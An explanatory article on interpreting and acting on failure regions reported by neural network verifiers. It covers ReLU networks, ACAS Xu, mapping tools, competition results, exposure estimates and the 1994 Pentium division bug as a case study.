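# What developers should do with the failure regions a neural network verifier reports

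## What a verifier reports when a network fails

A neural network verifier is a program that either proves a trained network meets a formal requirement on every input in a stated set, or finds an input in that set for which it does not. Testing cannot prove this, because the inputs are usually real numbers and no test suite covers all of them. Developers want such proofs for networks that steer aircraft, robots or vehicles, where a single wrong output can cause an accident. When the verifier finds a failure, someone has to decide whether the network can still go into service, and in what form. A single failing input is a poor basis for that decision, so some newer tools report where in the input space the failures lie.

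### Networks and properties

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit, or neuron, forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. Much of the verification literature deals with one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer then has the form

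h = max(0, Wx + b), y = w·h + c

where x is the input, h holds the values of the hidden neurons, y is the output, and training sets the weights W and w and the constants b and c.

A ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. As long as no ReLU switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The network is therefore piecewise linear. It divides the input space into polytopes (regions with flat sides) and applies a different linear formula on each. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

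*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) includes a worked example of a toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. For the input (1, 0), the hidden neurons' weighted sums are 5 and −1. The ReLUs turn these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5.

Whether −5 is a bad output depends on the property, the formal requirement on the network. A property has a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the safe outputs for those inputs. In the toy example, the precondition is that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the domain is the square [0,1] × [0,1]. The postcondition is that the output is at least 0. The input (1, 0) lies in the square and gives −5, so the network violates the property.

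Most papers write the postcondition the other way round, which can confuse a newcomer. They let Q stand for the *unwanted* outputs and ask whether there is an input x with

P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

where N is the network and P the precondition. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) poses the problem in this form and notes that it is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Under this convention "satisfiable" is the bad answer, since it means that an unwanted output exists.

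### Three verdicts

A query to a verifier ends in one of three ways.

| Verdict | Label in many papers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | UNSAT, "holds" | No input in the stated set violates the property |
| Counterexample | SAT, "violated" | The verifier returns one input that violates it |
| Undecided | timeout, "unknown" | The verifier reached neither answer within its time or precision |

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the field's annual competition do this. They feed the submitted input to a fixed reference implementation and count a violation as established only if the input lies in the stated set and the computed output breaks the property. A "proved" verdict can't be checked this quickly. The competition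 does not yet require tools to produce a proof that a second program could verify, though Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal. For now, the scoring discourages overconfidence by giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for an undecided query and −150 for a wrong answer.

Undecided verdicts come largely from the number of possible ReLU on/off patterns. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that when a solver encodes each ReLU as an either/or choice, its search space grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Modern tools avoid most of these case splits, but not all. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, the best tool decided 38 of 60 queries about image classifiers. Its 22 undecided verdicts are not evidence for or against the networks.

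### From one counterexample to a map

A counterexample proves that the network fails on at least one input, but it doesn't show how large the set of failing inputs is or whether that set forms one patch or many. For the toy network, (1, 0) could be a rare exception in a corner of the square, or most of the square could fail too.

To check whether the first counterexample is typical, Marzari and colleagues have the verifier search the square for an input that satisfies the property as well as one that violates it. If no input violates the property, the whole square is safe, and if none satisfies it, the whole square fails. The toy square contains both kinds of input, so the method cuts it in half and repeats both searches on each half, continuing until every remaining box is wholly safe or wholly failing. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the square has 10,201 points, and the procedure finds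 that 8,951 of them (87.7%) fail, so the first counterexample was typical.

The output of such a procedure is a list of boxes, each with a label. A box on which the network violates the property is a *failure region*. The full list, which divides the domain into proved-safe, failing and undecided regions, is a *failure map*. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, print a small example for another network on the same square. Its safe part consists of two boxes:

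- first input from 0.5 to 1, second input anywhere from 0 to 1;
- first input from 0 to 0.24, second input from 0 to 0.49.

Together these boxes cover about 62% of the square. (The toy network above must be a different one, since its failing input (1, 0) lies in the first box.) A developer can see from such a list which inputs are a concern, and a program can check the current input against it.

Maps of real networks are rarely this tidy. For a ReLU network and a linear requirement on the output, the failing set is a union of polytopes whose sides can run at any angle. Boxes can only approximate a slanted boundary, so a tool has to stop splitting them at some point and leave a strip undecided. Suppose the failing boxes make up a share *f* of the domain and the undecided ones a share *u*. If the labels are right, the true failing share lies between *f* and *f* + *u*. *Probabilistic Verification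 of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a range of this kind for probabilities instead of volumes. Its method searches for safe and unsafe regions of the input space and derives guaranteed limits on the probability that the network behaves safely.

The extra detail matters most when a developer has several candidate networks and all of them fail. Marzari and colleagues compared small networks with two inputs on a single property. A conventional verifier returns the same result for all of them, yet one network violated the property on 20.78% of the domain and another on 68.05%. Violations may also be confined to a small area around the counterexample in one network and scattered across the domain in another. An operator can avoid one small area far more easily than hundreds, so the two cases call for different remedies.

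### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Much of this literature tests its methods on one system. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems. It tells a drone whether to turn in order to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. There are five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities:

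- the distance to the intruder;
- the intruder's direction;
- its heading;
- the speeds of the two aircraft (two quantities);
- the time until they lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results as a table of scores covering 120 million states. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table took up more than 2 GB even after they had thinned it out by a factor of 180, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. They trained a ReLU network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage about a thousandfold. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table. They still warned of "significant certification concerns", which simulation could not remove because a network accepts infinitely many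 inputs between the simulated ones.

Later work replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and rounded time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs, and all 45 together need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues tested an early verifier on these networks and wrote ten properties for them. One requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another, property 2, requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone.

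Getting a verdict on networks of this size was hard in 2017 but is no longer the obstacle. That year, proving property 1 on 41 of the networks took about four and a half days of computation in total, and the runs on the other four timed out. Property 7 stayed undecided. In the 2026 competition, the same ten properties made up 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools decided all of them, with 139 proved and 47 violated.

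The 47 violations differ in how much of the domain fails. Property 2, for example, fails on most of the networks. Marzari and colleagues sampled a million random points per network and estimated that the property fails on 0.15% of the domain for one network and 2.8% for another, almost 19 times as much, although both networks receive the same verdict. These percentages measure volume, so they equal the probability of failure only if inputs in operation are spread evenly over the whole domain, which is not true of real air traffic.

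Some violations also turn out to be acceptable behaviour. *Reluplex* records counterexamples to property 2 on 35 networks, but the behaviour was later found acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may receive another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away. On this reading, the property was stricter than necessary. The verifier worked correctly, but it took someone who knew the system to work out what the result meant.

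### The open question and five responses

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that once a verifier has deemed a network unsafe, "it is not clear what practitioners should do". They analysed hundreds of networks trained for simple navigation tasks. Nearly all succeeded in simulation, but none was safe on its entire input domain. A developer who rejects every network with a counterexample may therefore have none left to use.

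Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) begin *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* by observing that formal verification can certify a learned controller, then ask, "But what should be done when verification fails?" They see problems with two obvious answers. Blocking the action that leads directly into an unsafe state may come too late, because the real mistake happened several steps earlier. Retraining the network changes its behaviour everywhere and may create new failures.

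The responses on offer fall into five groups:

- *Retraining* changes the weights by further training on the failing inputs or regions, as in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), with no guarantee that behaviour elsewhere stays as it was.
- *Patching* changes the network by a constructed edit that provably corrects the named inputs or regions, which is the route that Kresse and colleagues take.
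- *Domain narrowing* leaves the network alone and forbids operation on some inputs, through an operating limitation or a design constraint.
- *Abstention* keeps the network in service but ignores its output whenever the current input lies in a listed region, where a fallback (another component, a procedure or a person) acts instead.
- *Acceptance* releases the network with the failure still in it, together with a recorded justification of why the failure is tolerable.

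A developer can respond differently to different regions. A large region that operation visits often may justify retraining, while a sliver at the edge of the domain may need only an operating limitation. Undecided regions need a response too. Kresse and colleagues point out that a controller nobody can certify may still be safe, because verifiers analyse a larger set of behaviours than the real one. The cautious course is to treat an undecided region as failing until someone proves otherwise. Corsi and colleagues do this by keeping a run-time safeguard active wherever they lack a proof of safety. Some of the resulting restrictions will apply to inputs the network would have handled correctly.

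## Checking how complete and reliable the map is

A cautious developer restricts a network wherever the map doesn't show it to be safe. If the map is coarse, the developer will therefore exclude some inputs that the network handles safely. If the map wrongly labels a region safe, the network will be left unrestricted where it may fail. How likely either problem is depends on how the tool made the map. Some tools prove every label, while others infer labels from random samples.

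### Exact splitting and its cost

The exact method is the repeated halving used to map the toy network. It calls an ordinary verifier up to twice for each box. Every label is proved if the verifier is complete, meaning that it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Marzari and colleagues warn that the method can overstate the number of failing inputs if the verifier is incomplete.

These calls make the exact count slow. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs and the same hidden layers, it had not finished after 24 hours, and it also timed out on the ACAS Xu networks.

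Better engineering can only help so much. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the failing inputs, a problem they call #DNN-Verification, is #P-complete. The class #P includes problems such as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Their proof turns a formula into a network in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one failing input. A fast method for counting failing inputs would therefore also count satisfying assignments quickly, and computer scientists don't expect to find a method that does. Listing the regions (AllDNN-Verification) is at least as hard as counting the failing inputs, since adding up the sizes of the listed regions gives the count.

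This all but rules out a method that draws an exact map of every network in time polynomial in the network's size. No fast deterministic method can always get within a constant factor of the true count either, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out exact maps of particular small networks, maps with an undecided strip, or randomised methods that accept a small chance of error.

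### Labelling boxes by sampling

ε-ProVe, the tool that Marzari and colleagues built for AllDNN-Verification, accepts such a chance. It draws *n* random inputs from a box and runs the network on them. If all the outputs satisfy the property, it labels the box safe, and if all violate it, failing. Otherwise it splits the box and tests the parts, down to a minimum size ε. Boxes that are still mixed at that size stay off the safe list.

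The tool mapped two-input networks in under half a second, and the safe area it found was within about 2% of the exact figure. It mapped each ACAS Xu network in less than half a minute.

The guarantee behind a "safe" label takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that the truly safe share of a box is *p*, and that *p* is smaller than some target *R*. One random input from the box is safe with probability *p*, so *n* independent inputs are all safe with probability *pⁿ*, which is less than *Rⁿ*. A box that misses the target therefore passes the test with probability below *Rⁿ*. If all *n* samples are safe, a developer can claim that at least a fraction *R* of the box is safe, with confidence

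1 − Rⁿ.

To keep the chance of error below δ, the tool needs n ≥ ln δ / ln R samples. For R = 0.995 and a confidence of 99.99%, δ is 0.0001 and

n ≥ ln 0.0001 / ln 0.995 ≈ 1,837.5,

so 1,838 samples are enough for one box.

The developer wants all the labels on the map to be correct at once. The chance that at least one of *k* tests gives a wrong label is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound). For 1,000 boxes, each test is therefore allowed a thousandth of the permitted error, or 10⁻⁷. This raises *n* to 3,216 samples per box, 75% more than for a single box.

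*k* should include every box that the tool tests, even those it later splits, because each test of a bad box is another chance to accept it. Marzari and colleagues count only the returned boxes in their guarantee. The stricter count adds little computation. If the tool tests 20,000 boxes, *n* rises to 3,814.

The remaining 0.5% of each box is unproved. None, some or all of the inputs in it may fail, and the failing inputs could be clustered together. In a five-dimensional box, such as one for ACAS Xu, a block with sides 35% as long as the box's takes up about 0.5% of the volume. An aircraft encounter could stay inside such a block for several decisions in a row.

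Marzari and colleagues tested the guarantee by running an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for one two-input network. Two of the boxes contained failing inputs, which made up 0.03% and 0.05% of their area. Both figures are well within the permitted 0.5%, but they show that "safe" in a sampled map is a statistical label. A developer who needs a proof can run a verifier on each safe box, which takes far less computation than having the verifier find the boxes.

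### Enclosing the failing set with polytopes

Other tools still provide proofs but only approximate the boundaries of the failing set. The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it, so the failing set is the preimage of the unsafe outputs. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which approximates a preimage with polytopes. It can compute an under-approximation, which lies entirely inside the preimage, or an over-approximation, which contains all of it.

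PREMAP2 starts by finding the ReLUs that could be either on or off in the region it is studying. It encloses each of them between two straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum *z* can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, for instance, the upper line is 0.75(*z* + 1). At *z* = 0 this line gives 0.75 where the ReLU gives 0, so the enclosure has some slack. With all uncertain ReLUs enclosed, the tool can compute two linear functions that bound the whole network. Let *g*(x) be a score that is at least 0 exactly when the output is unsafe. Then

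a·x + b ≤ g(x) ≤ a′·x + b′

for every input x in the region. Where the lower function is at least 0, the network certainly fails, and these inputs form an under-approximation of the failing set. Where the upper function is negative, the network cannot fail, so the rest of the region is an over-approximation.

To tighten the bounds, the tool picks one uncertain neuron and splits the region into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off. That ReLU is exactly linear in each part, so it no longer adds slack to the bounds. In the experiments, the tool stopped once an under-approximation covered 90% of the preimage, once an over-approximation exceeded it by no more than 10%, or after ten minutes. The polytopes are valid whenever the tool stops. Splitting on neurons instead of inputs makes higher-dimensional problems feasible. Björklund and colleagues applied the tool to square and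 rectangular patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in small images.

PREMAP2 provides a proof for the polytopes it reports, but it estimates their volumes from random samples, so the failing share is also an estimate. With 2,000 samples, its 90% confidence intervals were less than one percent wide for most tasks.

None of these methods deals directly with closed-loop properties, which concern how the controller and the physical system behave together over time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) first proves that a physical system stays safe for unlimited time as long as every action stays within certain limits, which depend on the state. It then checks whether the network's actions always stay within those limits. The limits usually involve polynomials and combinations of "and" and "or", which most verifiers can't handle.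 The paper's algorithm, Mosaic, therefore breaks the check into linear queries for an ordinary verifier and then examines the candidate failure regions exactly.

The verifier NCubeV can list every failure region of a ReLU network, meaning every region where the network leaves the limits proven to keep the system safe. On a vertical collision avoidance system, it was used to prove some scenarios safe for unlimited time and to list the failure regions in others. The network can leave these limits without causing a collision, because they are sufficient for safety but may not be necessary.

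### Shorter maps

A correct map can still be too long to use, because thousands of tiny boxes are hard for an engineer to interpret and a run-time check has to search them. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tool called RF-ProVe. The tool labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network and trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, and the tool keeps those in which every training sample belongs to the target set. It then draws new samples from any box that has too few and discards the box if one falls outside the target set.

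On a formation-flying task, each tool's target was to cover 90% of the inputs for which the network chooses a given pair of actions. PREMAP is the predecessor of PREMAP2.

| Tool | Regions | Target set covered | Wrongly included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Without the fresh samples, the share of wrongly included inputs rose to 3.4% on this task and 3.5% on a simulated moon landing, because boxes with few training samples had looked pure by chance.

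### Which way a map may err

The consequences of incomplete coverage depend on which set the tool maps and how the system uses the map. If RF-ProVe maps the failing set with 90% coverage, a tenth of the failing inputs are missing from the list, and a system that abstains only on listed regions will use the network on those inputs. If the tool maps the safe set instead and the system abstains everywhere else, the missing tenth of safe inputs only causes unnecessary abstentions.

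| Response | What the map has to supply | Harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention or domain narrowing | An over-approximation of the failing set | A failing input is missing from the list |
| Patching | Regions in a form that the method accepts, such as points or polytopes | A failing input lies outside the patched regions and stays wrong |
| Acceptance | An upper bound on the failing share | The bound is too low |
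| Retraining | Examples of failing inputs | Few, since the developer has to verify the new network anyway |

For abstention and narrowing, the simplest over-approximation is everything outside the proved-safe regions. This includes the undecided regions, which can contain many safe inputs. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe listed 97.47% of the domain for property 2 as safe, while a million random samples gave an estimate of 99.25%. A system that abstained outside the list would abstain on 2.53% of the domain to avoid failures on about 0.75%. More splitting would narrow the gap but make the list longer.

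To decide whether to accept a network, developers need a limit on how much of the domain can fail, and they can calculate one from a sampled map. If the boxes labelled safe make up a share *s* of the domain and at least a fraction *R* of each is safe, the failing share is at most 1 − *Rs*. For the same network, this limit is 1 − 0.995 × 0.9747, or about 3.0% of the volume.

CountingProVe, a tool by Marzari and colleagues, computes an upper bound on the failing share of the input domain without mapping the failure regions. It finds a lower bound on the safe share and subtracts it from 1. To get that lower bound, it samples safe inputs, cuts the domain so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count its safe inputs exactly, then scales the count back up and divides it by a safety factor 2^β.

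The average result of a round is the true share divided by 2^β. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then implies that a round's result exceeds the true share with probability at most 2^−β. The tool takes the lowest result of *t* rounds, which is too high only if every round's result is too high. With β = 0.02 and *t* = 350, this happens with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. On the ACAS Xu network above, CountingProVe put the failing share between 0.45% and 5.01% after about four hours. The bound from ε-ProVe's map is tighter and took 27 seconds, but it depends on the labels of thousands of boxes.

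### How far verifiers reach, and where they go wrong

The 2026 verification competition gives an idea of what the underlying verifiers can handle. Ladner and colleagues report on 3,618 queries about 553 networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, including all 18 about the largest network, an image classifier. Other queries concerned the stability of a simulated quadrotor, the limits of a power grid, and whether a part's estimated remaining life falls when sensor readings worsen. Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights remain hard to verify. No tool proved any of 45 queries about them, though α,β-CROWN found violations in 36.

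Most of these queries cover a small set of inputs, such as one image with slight changes to its pixels, so a verdict on a large network covers much less than a map of it would. Apart from the ACAS Xu networks, the largest network that ε-ProVe mapped in its published tests had 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools drew at least one penalty in the main track:

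| Tool | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These figures mix wrong verdicts with claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's total is partly due to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A false alarm restricts the network unnecessarily, but developers can catch it by rerunning the counterexample. A false "proved" puts a failing region on the map's safe list, where it goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

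The competition's vision transformer queries show how such an error could go unnoticed. ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The team that proposed these queries had filtered out nearly all cases with known counterexamples, and it cautions that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have the better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The scoring can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it gave ACT full marks. ACT received three penalties on ACAS Xu, where counterexamples are easier to find.

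Two competition benchmarks address this problem. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and the other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where standard searches rarely reach. SoundnessBench accounted for α,β-CROWN's only penalty and eight of NeuralSAT's. A developer can likewise plant known failures in a copy of the network and check that the mapping tool finds them. It also helps to confirm the safe regions with a second verifier built on a different method.

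### Gaps between the proof and the deployed system

A sound verifier can still produce a misleading map if the network it analyses differs from the deployed one. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. Rounding depends on the hardware, the software library and the order of operations, so an input close to the boundary of a failure region may pass on one machine and fail on another.

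In earlier years, the competition organisers accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. In 2026 they required the input to meet its constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraint by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the result couldn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the classification of borderline cases still depends on numerical details. Developers can make a map more reliable by proving a slightly stricter property, with a margin larger than any difference they expect between the verified and the deployed network. They can also run random inputs from the safe regions on the deployed hardware, and the formula 1 − Rⁿ applies to this test too.

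Preprocessing creates a wider gap between what the verifier checks and what the whole system does. In one set of competition queries, a large language model converts a sentence into a vector, and a small classifier with 30 inputs decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier analyses only the classifier, so it can prove that every vector in a box receives the right label, but not that every rewording of the sentence produces a vector in that box. A controller has the same gap if its inputs first pass through sensors, filters and scaling. Some benchmark designers close part of the gap by building the surrounding calculations into the network. For instance, the queries about safety certificates for control systems include the system's dynamics and its control policy.

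The property may also be incomplete. One that is too strict, like property 2 of ACAS Xu, only produces failure regions that nobody needs to fix. One that is too weak is more dangerous, because the map shows no failure where one exists. Coverage can be thin even in the standard test case. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, but properties 5 to 10 on only one network each. A map for property 2 also doesn't show how the network behaves when the intruder is close, since those inputs lie outside the property's domain. Before relying on a map, a developer therefore has to list which hazards, networks and input ranges the properties cover, and treat the rest as undecided.

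## Rating the regions by exposure, severity and cause

Once the labels on a map are reliable, the developer has to decide which regions matter. Size is a poor guide, because a large region may contain no real inputs and a tiny one may lie where inputs are most concentrated. Some failures also do little harm, and some originate outside the network.

### From volume to probability

The *exposure* of a region is the probability that an input met in operation falls in it. Write p(x) for the density of operational inputs and F for the failing set. Then

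P(failure per decision) = ∫_F p(x) dx ≤ p_max · vol(F),

where p_max is the highest density anywhere in F. If the whole domain has volume 1, evenly spread inputs have density 1 everywhere, and the probability equals the volume. Suppose instead that F takes up 0.1% of the domain and that inputs there are up to 50 times denser than an even spread. Then F can receive up to 50 × 0.001 = 5% of all inputs, and the network might fail on one decision in 20. The true figure may be much lower, because the density may reach its peak at a single point of F.

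A developer can apply the bound to each region separately, using the highest density in that region, and add up the results. An over-approximation of F still gives a valid upper bound, since extra volume only raises it.

Small probabilities add up when a controller makes many decisions. At one decision per second, an exposure of one in a million averages 0.0036 failures an hour, or about one every 280 hours. This average holds even if the failures cluster.

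The difficult part is finding the density. Software reliability engineers call a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use an *operational profile*. To assess a learned component with one, a developer can divide the domain into cells and calculate

P(failure per decision) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of operational inputs that fall in cell *i* and fᵢ is the share of those on which the network fails. The map supplies the second factor, which is 0 for a proved-safe cell and 1 for a failing one. For an undecided cell, the cautious value is 1. The weights have to come from elsewhere, such as flight logs, simulation or expert judgement. The probabilistic verifier by Li, Chen and colleagues has the same dependence, since its guaranteed limits apply only to the input distribution the developer supplies.

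Logs can give an upper bound on a region's exposure even if no logged input falls in it. If none of *N* independent inputs falls in the region, its exposure is at most about 3/*N* with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for sampled boxes. Decisions made a second apart on the same flight are far from independent, so the number of flights may be a better value for *N* than the number of decisions.

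### The Pentium division bug

Two exposure estimates for the same failing set can differ widely, as they did in a 1994 dispute over Intel's Pentium processor, which sometimes divided incorrectly.

The Pentium computed quotients digit by digit, as in long division, but in base 4. At each step it looked up the next digit in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. The digits ranged from −2 to 2, so a negative digit could correct an earlier one that was slightly too large. Five entries held 0 instead of 2. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows that this error is too large for later digits to correct.

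The five bad entries make up 0.24% of the table, but only about one in 9 billion divisions of two random numbers hit one of them. Edelman explains that this is rare because the algorithm can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor has six consecutive ones at a particular place in its binary digits.

Tim Coe, an engineer who designed arithmetic hardware, reconstructed the Pentium's division algorithm from a list of wrong answers and worked out which divisors could produce errors. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* gives his five bands, which lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 and recur at those numbers multiplied by powers of two. The band below 3 starts at about 2.9999914. Most divisions by a number in a band are still correct, because the error also depends on the numerator, so the bands over-approximate the failing set. The best-known failure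 is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, whose divisor is one less than 3 × 2²⁰. The Pentium returned 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Intel found the fault in its own tests in mid-1994 and quietly corrected the design, as *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts. In October the mathematician Thomas Nicely came across it while computing with prime numbers, and he told other users. Intel replied that an average spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. On 12 December IBM put the figure at once in 24 days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. IBM Research (1994) set out the assumptions behind both figures:

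| | Intel | IBM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division fails | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million | 90 |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million | 4,200 |
| Average time between errors | 9 million days | 24 days | about 380,000 |

(Nine million days is closer to 24,600 years than to 27,000.)

Intel and IBM agreed about the flaw in the chip but disagreed about which numbers people would divide. Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely in both the numerator and the divisor, which amounts to treating volume as exposure. IBM objected that people calculate with short decimals. A computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, for example, gets a number very slightly below 3, which falls in a dangerous band. When IBM combined random short decimals, between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 250 of the results were dangerous divisors. It settled on 1 in 1,000, estimated that 1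 in 100,000 numerators would then cause an error, and multiplied the two to get 1 in 100 million.

But most of the gap comes from the number of divisions. IBM assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 5,000 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day. Gwennap called this reasoning "transparently fallacious", because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates. The bug is deterministic, so a division that came out right once will come out right every time. He also noted that IBM sold a competing processor. He still thought the bug could harm some users. An engineering program might perform 100 million divisions a day and, even at Intel's rate per division, produce an error about every three months. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Both IBM, Intel Off on Error Rate* (1994) reported that tests by the magazine PC Week found up to one error every 44 days for heavy users.

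Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, measured how strongly the rate depends on the inputs:

| Inputs | Divisions per error |
|---|---|
| Random bit patterns | 9 billion |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from the number 1 | 4 million |
| Whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by one millionth | 400 |

The last row counts only relative errors of at least one in a million. The set of failing inputs is the same throughout, but its exposure varies by a factor of more than 20 million. Intel's rate agreed with the results of more than a trillion test divisions, so it was a good estimate for random inputs. More tests of that kind would have made the estimate more precise but would not have revealed the other two rates.

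Intel's estimate has held up better for ordinary users. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in actual use. That evidence is limited, since the chip gave no warning when it returned a wrong answer.

### The workaround and the recall

Moler (1994), in *A New Hardware/Software Pentium FDIV Workaround*, describes a software remedy that he devised with Coe and the programmer Terje Mathisen. Before each division, the program checks whether the divisor lies in one of the dangerous bands. If so, it multiplies the dividend and divisor by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged and moves the divisor outside those bands.

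An earlier version used 3/4 instead. This factor moves a divisor just below 6,144 from one dangerous band into another, just below 4,608. A remedy that moves inputs out of one failure region therefore needs to be checked against all the regions. The team later widened the bands because they had not managed to prove that every divisor outside the original ones was safe. On a faulty chip, the wider check increased the time for a division from 40 processor cycles to about 60.

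At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could persuade it that they needed accurate division, in effect estimating exposure one user at a time. It initially refused to release the study behind its own estimate, and Moler (2016) recalls in *The Pentium Papers* that nobody believed the figures. A week after IBM's announcement, Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked and set aside $475 million for this. Moler remembers very few requests in the following months, but the Los Angeles Times (1997) wrote that Intel had to replace millions of chips.

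A developer who wants to accept a failure region because of its low exposure has to state which users and workloads the exposure estimate covers, and the people who bear the risk need to be able to check the estimate. An average over all users is of little use to an engineer whose program divides 100 million times a day.

### Adversaries and changes in use

An exposure estimate is valid only if inputs arrive without regard to where the network fails, and an adversary looks for those places. Once Coe had published his example, anyone could make a faulty Pentium give a wrong answer every time, although random numbers would do so once in 9 billion divisions. An adversary can concentrate all the inputs on a single failing point, so the density bound p_max has no useful limit. For a region that an attacker can reach, the developer should set the exposure to 1 and rank the region by severity alone.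 Physical limits still restrict which regions an attacker can reach. For example, someone flying an intruder aircraft can choose its course but can't exceed its top speed.

Usage can also change without hostile intent. A drone may move from farmland to a city, or a new sensor may shift the readings. If the probability of any set of inputs changes by at most *d*, the exposure of a failure region can rise by at most *d*, but this limit is weak when the original exposure is small. For example, if the exposure was one in a million and *d* is 1%, the new exposure could be just over 1%, about ten thousand times as high.

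A limit on the increase in density is more useful, because exposure grows at most *k*-fold if no input becomes more than *k* times as likely as before. Developers can rarely prove such a limit for a new use, so they need to record the operational profile behind each rating and count how often inputs enter the listed regions in service. If inputs enter a region more often than estimated, its rating no longer holds.

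### Severity and reachability

Two regions with equal exposure can differ greatly in the harm they cause. According to Gwennap, more than 80% of the Pentium's errors lay beyond the sixth significant digit, where a typical spreadsheet user would not notice them. But small errors can spread. In Pratt's random-arithmetic experiment, the program stored each result and used it in later calculations. Twelve division errors occurred in the first 50 million divisions. Their effects seemed to have disappeared until a later calculation combined two wrong values, which led to about 1,700 further errors.

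The severity of a wrong output depends on what the rest of the system does with it. A bad steering command may do no harm if the controller corrects it a second later, but it may cause a collision if it is repeated for ten seconds. To rate a region, a developer can simulate the whole system, including the network, the vehicle and any operator, starting from inputs inside the region. The worst outcome in these simulations determines the severity rating, which in aviation is one of the severity classes in the certification rules.

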